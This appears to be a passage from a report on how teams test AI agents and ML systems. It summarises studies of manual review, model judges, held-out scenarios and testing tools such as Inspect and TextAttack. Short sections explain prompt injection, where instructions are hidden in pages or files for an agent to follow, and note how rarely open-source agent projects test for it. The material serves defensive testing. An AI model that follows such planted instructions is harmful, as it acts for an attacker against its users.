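Wang and colleagues used a language model to draft the requirements, cases and grading rules, and model judges to grade most of the results. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the material, judged the new agents and was also one of the builders. It didn't get the highest average on that part of the benchmark, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but a misunderstanding by the model could have affected both the tests and the grades.

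A team can protect its refund scenarios by holding some of them back from developers. The reserved scenarios should cover the whole policy, including combinations that the visible ones leave out, such as a faulty item bought with a gift card. Once developers have used a reserved scenario to fix the agent, it becomes a regression test, which checks that an old fault hasn't returned. The team then needs a new unseen scenario to replace it. Tools like Bloom can produce new scenarios, but the new set may be easier or harder than the old one, so to compare two versions of the agent, the team should run both on the same new scenarios.

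## How teams test in practice and what the tools cover

Many teams have no fixed set of test scenarios, so they can't hold any back from their developers. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 teams whose agents had real users, 14 in full production and 6 in pilots. The study ran from April to November 2025. Fifteen of the teams had no benchmark set (a curated collection of tasks with expected outputs). They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results.

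The other five had built their own sets. One started from scratch with answers labelled by experts, and four used material they already had, such as logs and support tickets. In regulated fields, where there is little public data, teams spent months collecting and labelling examples. A team that sold voice agents had to fit each one to the client's tools and the local way of speaking, so a test set for one client would have been of little use for the next.

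### How teams check agents in use

Pan and colleagues also ran an online survey, which drew 306 responses. They analysed the 86 about agents in production or pilots. Only 31 people answered the question about evaluation methods, and they could choose more than one method.

| Method | Respondents | Share | 95 percent Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check the outputs | 23 of 31 | 74% | 57% to 86% |
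| Model judge | 16 of 31 | 52% | 35% to 68% |
| Fixed rules | 13 of 31 | 42% | 26% to 59% |

The intervals account only for random sampling error. The researchers found respondents through a Berkeley summit, an online course, a meetup and their own networks, so the true uncertainty is larger. They also write that 74 percent of agents depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several answers, so we can't tell which method a team relied on most. About 12 of the 16 people who used model judges also had humans check outputs.

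People check an agent's outputs in two ways. Before release, experts grade its answers to find out whether it is good enough. After release, somebody reviews each action and decides whether to approve it. For example, an engineer reads the agent's proposed fix for a server fault and decides whether to apply it. This review protects the user in that one case, but the case can be reused as a test only if somebody records it and the verdict.

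The interviewed teams that used model judges always combined them with human review. In two of them, the judge gave each answer a confidence score, and experts read the answers with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. Without the random sample, nobody would notice mistakes the judge made with high confidence.

### What the 76.6 percent measures

The most quoted number on manual testing comes from *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024), a study of Microsoft teams that were adding language models to products. In its survey, 76.6 percent of respondents reported manual effort. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) misreports this as a share of effort, writing that the teams "spend 76.6% of effort on manual testing". The survey didn't measure hours, so someone who checks outputs for an hour a week counts as much as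 someone who does nothing else.

Nahar and colleagues interviewed 26 people and then emailed a survey to 12,878 employees who had contributed to code repositories containing language-model code. They received 332 responses (under 3 percent), and only 182 of those dealt with language-model components. People who found manual testing a burden may have been more likely to reply, so the survey may overstate how common that complaint is.

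The same survey asked which practices people had tried:

| Practice | Had tried it |
|---|---|
| Model judges for subjective qualities | 50.6% |
| Automatic tests that accept a range of answers | 43.3% |
| Automatic tests of the whole product | 38.2% |
| Automatic evaluation on a regular schedule | 29.6% |

Very few respondents had tried one of these methods without finding it useful. The share was highest for model judges, at 3.3 percent. But 65.6 percent of respondents reported that evaluations by language models were unreliable and that they often had to repeat one to find out whether a failure was real. Nahar and colleagues also found teams using model judges for tasks where a rule would have worked better, such as checking the syntax of generated code.

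Some of the difficulty came from engineers' training. One interviewee described engineers who treated a benchmark like unit tests and wanted every case to pass, even though 63 failures might simply show the limits of the system. These problems are older than language models. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components*, by Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, combined 50 interview and survey studies from 2010 to 2022, covering more than 4,758 practitioners. Quality assurance was already among the main difficulties in those studies.

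### Informal checks

Microsoft has specialists and internal tools that most companies lack. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people at organisations from tiny startups to large corporations. Nearly all of them built products on models that other companies had trained. Seventeen collected feedback from users, 15 consulted experts and 13 had tried automatic tests. Twelve began with what they called "vibe checks", trying the system on a few inputs and judging the outputs by feel.

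A vibe check can be fairly systematic. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, read the lines aloud to hear whether a real person might say them, and recorded scores out of ten in a large spreadsheet. Someone who built an educational product noted what was wrong with each disappointing story and turned the notes into criteria for later ones. This is close to the first steps of error analysis, though neither person called it that.

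Several participants used public leaderboards to choose a model, but none ran a standard benchmark suite on the finished product. Simple user ratings didn't help much. For example, a thumbs-down on a legal answer doesn't show whether the answer cited the wrong case or misread the right one. Watching people use the product gave more information and sometimes changed what counted as a failure. In tests of a voice system for cars, the model occasionally did something only loosely related to the request, which the engineers considered a bug but the user found delightful.

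*Testing the Untestable?* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 99 student reports on 21 team projects, found that students work in a similar way. The most common approach was exploring the system by hand with some goals in mind, followed by trying things without a plan. This is weak evidence about companies, and the students had just been taught exploratory testing.

### From a poor score to a repair

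Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people, 17 of whom had trouble turning test results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the results-actionability gap. One participant's team measured groundedness, or how well the documents the system retrieved support its answer. When the participant asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5, the best reply was that it would watch for trends. Nobody would say whether a bad enough score would lead them to withdraw the product.

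Some test results are too vague to act on. A young Black woman who tried a training chatbot found it patronising, which hadn't occurred to its developers. They accepted the criticism but couldn't tell from it whether to change the tone, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation. A precise result, such as a low score, can also be hard to act on, because the cause could be the prompt, the model, the temperature, the retrieval settings or a combination.

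The researchers advise changing one thing at a time and recording what happens. For a system with six settings and three options for each, this takes 13 experiments, one for the current version and two for each setting, whereas testing every combination would take 729. Like other one-at-a-time methods, this can miss changes that help only in combination. For example, a longer extract from the documents may help only with a new prompt. On a small test set, an apparent improvement may also be due to chance. Suppose a change fixes five of 100 cases and breaks two. If the two versions were equally good, at least five of the seven changed results would be fixes about 23 percent of the time.

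Testing a suspected cause directly, for example by pasting the right document into the prompt, is often quicker than trying every setting. Van der Maden and colleagues attribute the gap largely to the many interacting parts of language-model products. But the practitioners Balayn and colleagues interviewed about an image classifier also relied mostly on trial and error, so at least part of the gap probably comes from how people look for causes.

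One participant said that when problems come to light late in development, everyone agrees to release the product and deal with them afterwards. Better diagnosis wouldn't change that decision. It would help more to agree in advance on which result will stop a release and who has the authority to stop it.

### What open-source agent projects test

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined project files rather than interviewing people about what they do. They reviewed the code, settings, documentation and tests of 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 GitHub stars by May 2026.

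| Kind of test in the project | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team-like tests | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt-injection, jailbreak or other adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% |

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, file or message, hoping the agent will follow them. A project can appear in several rows, and the boundary between the last two is unclear because both include red-team tests.

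The security tests are often specific to agents. The browser-use project, which lets a model control a web browser, checks that the agent can't open forbidden sites and that password fields are removed from a page before the page reaches the model. Evaluations for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, check whether the model chooses the expected tools over several steps. Injection tests are narrower. One project checks that its software rejects context file names that contain hidden line breaks or point outside the permitted folder.

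These figures show only whether a kind of test is present, so one neglected file counts as much as a thorough suite. Dai and colleagues make no claim about how well the tests work. A missing test is also weaker evidence of a gap in testing when a company owns the project. The owners of Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, both in the sample, can run tests that they don't publish, whereas a volunteer project is less likely to have a private test laboratory.

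Even so, the figure in the last row is very low. The reviewers identified 45 projects in which untrusted text might influence a sensitive action, though they describe these as cases that need review, not confirmed vulnerabilities. Safeguards were much more common than injection tests. Of the 148 projects in which a model could run commands on the computer, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation. Developers seem to put more work into blocking dangerous actions than into testing whether an attacker can get around those safeguards.

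### Whether this is only system testing

Klain (2026), in *Turns Out Testing is Hard*, accuses Dai and colleagues of "novelty laundering", which means presenting an old idea as a discovery by giving it a fashionable name. Dai and colleagues write about "model-to-process chains" and "workspace-to-persistent-state chains", and conclude that testers must follow an agent's actions through tools, permissions and outside services. Klain points out that software testers already call this system testing, which means testing the assembled product as well as its parts.

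Klain is largely right about the concept, since testers have long checked whether data from an untrusted source can reach a part of a program with more authority. The objection doesn't change the counts, but it makes them look worse, because if the knowledge is old, most of these projects have failed to apply it.

Prompt injection is harder to test for because a language model receives its instructions and the contents of a web page as one sequence of text, and no fixed rule guarantees that it will treat them differently. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually keep data separate from commands and test that separation. A language model that resists one malicious sentence may still follow a reworded version, so testers need to search for failing inputs as well as run a conventional system test.

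### Techniques that developers rarely use

*Understanding Machine Learning Testing in Practice*, by Cannavale, Pontillo and colleagues, examines 398 open-source projects that train their own models, selected in June 2025. In 146 of them, the researchers found a total of 2,018 files that appeared to test machine learning. Most relied on simple methods such as smoke tests, which check that the software runs without crashing, and rule-based checks, which compare an output with a reference value or a stated condition. Developers usually wrote these with general Python libraries such as PyTest and NumPy. Metamorphic tests were rare.

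A language model did most of the sorting, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the details. In a check of 126 files, about 31 percent of those the model classified as machine-learning tests were something else. When two researchers labelled the main testing method in 35 files, the model's label matched theirs for 17.

The evidence on tools is firmer, because a program can find the libraries a file imports without interpreting anything. The search found only one specialised testing library, TextAttack, which shows that specialised tools were uncommon in the files. Developers may still use the underlying methods without them. For example, a metamorphic test can take just a few lines of code to brighten a photograph, run the classifier again and compare the labels.

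Cannavale and colleagues then surveyed 100 people with experience of testing machine learning, recruited through a paid research platform from August 2025. Respondents said specialised tools took too much work to integrate and fitted poorly with how they already worked. Nearly half had no more than two years' experience with machine-learning systems, so their answers may not reflect what specialists need.

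### Testing agents that write code

Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 builders of software-engineering agents between February and May 2026 for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), and 18 said they lacked a trustworthy sign of whether an agent's work was good. Yet coding agents ought to be the easiest agents to test. Pan and colleagues describe them as a rare case in which developers get fast automatic feedback, because code either compiles or doesn't and tests either pass or fail.

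They gave several reasons:

- Existing tests become the oracle because they are available, and they can reject a better solution than the original. OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks found many such cases. Passing the tests also says little about whether other people will be able to maintain the code.
- The same agent can get different scores on two runs, so a developer can't tell whether a change made it worse.
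- Public benchmarks lose their value as companies optimise for them. One participant put their useful life at about three months.
- Setting up a realistic project, with all the other software it depends on, takes a lot of work that doesn't appear in the final score.

Fifteen of the 20 worked for large technology companies, so these problems persist even where money and expertise are plentiful, and the results may not apply to small firms. Several teams had responded by investing more in evaluation. One built a benchmark for almost every feature, and another had data scientists run evaluations after every release. In 2025, by contrast, 15 of 20 teams had no benchmark set, but the two studies cover different kinds of companies, so comparing them can't establish a trend.

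Lyu and colleagues then surveyed 80 other builders. About 78 percent rated one set of practices as effective: testing the smallest parts that can be judged separately, using executable checks first, using model judges only when necessary, and keeping a private set of tasks that changes over time. Respondents rated statements that the researchers had written, which tends to produce more agreement than asking an open question.

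Participants also described how an agent can behave differently after a company updates the online model it is built on, even though the agent's developers have changed nothing. A team that relies on occasional manual checks may first hear about this from its users. If the team has a saved set of scenarios, it can compare the agent's behavior before and after the update.

### What the tools automate

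Tools for testing models fall into five groups according to the job they do.

Slice reports give a measure for each group in the data. The open-source library Fairlearn needs the correct labels, the predictions and a column giving each case's group. Deepchecks can also search recorded features for groups on which the model does poorly, much as Slice Finder does.

Behavioural-test libraries generate and run tests that check whether a model meets stated expectations. CheckList creates test cases by filling in templates and applies its three types of test. Giskard scans a model for common weaknesses, such as sensitivity to typos.

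Adversarial libraries search for changes to an input that make a model fail. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which began at IBM, includes two such attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. TextAttack replaces words or characters in a text, within limits the tester sets, until the model's answer changes.

Evaluation harnesses run sets of tests and record the results. The UK's AI Security Institute released one called Inspect in 2024. An Inspect task has a dataset of inputs, a solver that produces the output, and a scorer that grades it. The solver can be a single model call or an agent with tools, and Inspect can run the agent's commands in an isolated environment. Petri, which simulates users and tool results, runs on Inspect.

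Trace viewers display each prompt, tool call and output in order. Inspect has one for its own logs. Langfuse collects traces from applications in use and lets reviewers add scores and comments.

| Job | Examples | What the tool automates | What the tester supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice reports | Fairlearn, Deepchecks | Scores for each group, some searches | Labelled cases and the features that define groups |
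| Behavioural tests | CheckList, Giskard | Producing variations, running them, counting failures | Expectations and a check that the variations are valid |
| Adversarial tests | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, TextAttack | The search for a damaging change | The model, starting examples and a limit on the change |
| Evaluation harnesses | Inspect | Running, repeating, isolating and recording tests | Scenarios, simulated tools and pass criteria |
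| Trace viewers | Langfuse, Inspect's viewer | Collecting and displaying each step | Code that records the steps and somebody to read them |

For the refund agent, a tester could use Inspect to run the coffee-grinder scenario five times on each of two models and check the database after every run. The tester would still have to supply the scenario and its pass criterion, and build a version of the refund tool that doesn't move real money.

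Some tools are better maintained than others. Meridian Labs released a major new version of Petri in May 2026. Researchers may stop updating the code they publish with a paper, and it may then fail to work with newer models or Python versions. A team should check a library's recent releases and unanswered bug reports before building a release process around it.

### Why people still do so much by hand

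Time is the most obvious explanation for manual checking, but it can also favor automation. Suppose a person needs 8 hours to check each release by hand. An automatic suite takes 80 hours to build and 1 hour per release to review, so it saves 7 hours each time and recovers the build time by the twelfth release. If the product changes so fast that the team also spends 5 hours per release revising scenarios and criteria, the suite saves only 2 hours each time and doesn't recover the build time until the fortieth. Manual checking can therefore be sensible for a young product but waste time once the product is mature.

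Running the tests also costs money. At 20 cents a run, 200 scenarios run five times each cost $200. A team that ran them after each of 30 daily code changes would spend $6,000 a day. Some teams in Lyu and colleagues' study reduce this cost by running a representative subset first and using smaller models where they can.

Privacy rules restrict what developers can learn from real use. At Microsoft, developers generally can't read customers' conversations with a model. Some teams therefore have a model judge read the conversations and report only on their quality. This can reveal that quality is falling, but developers can't read the failures to find out why, or check the judge's verdicts against the text. One team partly solved the problem of checking verdicts by showing users the judge's rating and asking whether they agreed. The developers saw the ratings and the users' responses without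 seeing the conversations. Limited access was also a problem for the outside testers in the AI Verify pilot.

Ready-made tests are harder to use on custom systems. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, and 17 had written their own agent software instead of using a standard framework, partly because they had to connect it to internal systems. A general test harness can still run such an agent, but someone has to connect the two and simulate the internal systems. This is consistent with the complaints about integration in Cannavale and colleagues' survey.

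Incentives matter too, although the evidence is mostly anecdotal. One person told van der Maden and colleagues that some teams release products without evaluating them. Another said that, early in a project, user tests matter only as far as they help win funding. Klain quotes a remark from a developers' conference about not liking "all this governance slowing me down". Such pressure can explain why teams skip tests or ignore the results, but it explains less well why they test by hand, since that also takes time.

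### Whether tools are scarce

The available tools have real gaps. One of the Microsoft interviewees said there were plenty of tools for evaluating a single call to a model, but none for a product in which a program ran between calls and fed its results into the next prompt, so the company built its own. That 2024 complaint is now partly out of date, because harnesses such as Inspect can run an agent through many steps. Tools for finding the cause of a failure have improved less. The best method that Chen and colleagues tested correctly identified the step at fault in only a third of failed runs.

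Other evidence suggests that teams have plenty of tools but lack the material to put into them. In 2024, Nahar and colleagues already pointed to long lists of tools and many competing startups. Dai and colleagues cite several published benchmarks for attacks on agents that use tools, so a lack of ready-made attacks can't fully explain why only eight of their 157 projects had injection tests. All five kinds of tool also need the tester to supply something specific to the project, such as a scenario, an expectation or a pass criterion.

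Part of the disagreement is over what counts as having a tool. A company may reasonably treat a free library as unavailable if connecting it to the company's systems takes three weeks. One person interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues had found many academic frameworks, none of them tested in a product, and couldn't tell which was best, so the team built its own.

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that manual judgement suits systems whose quality depends on context, and that researchers should help people do it better instead of trying to replace it. Their argument is convincing for the early stages of testing. The developers of the training chatbot couldn't have written a rule against patronising replies before somebody noticed the problem, and Shankar's work on criteria drift suggests that people often discover their criteria by reading outputs.

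The case for testing by hand is weaker when the tests have to be repeated. If someone reads 30 randomly chosen outputs and finds nothing wrong, the failure rate could still be almost 10 percent. A person can't reread hundreds of outputs after every update, and two people may judge the same output differently. Many participants also wanted to be more systematic, and 11 of the 19 were trying to turn informal checks into reusable tests. We can't tell from interviews alone whether they worked by hand because the task required it or because they hadn't had time to build anything better.

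General-purpose testing software is therefore widely available in 2026, but good local scenarios, agreed pass criteria and reliable ways to trace a failure to its cause are scarce. People have to write the scenarios and agree on the criteria, but tools could make this easier by turning a reviewer's comment into a saved test case, as Lee and Kahng's system does. None of the surveys or interviews compared similar teams with and without a particular tool, so they don't show how much manual work better software would save. In the small CheckList experiment, most of the improvement came with a written list of things to test, which is a reason not to expect too much from software alone.
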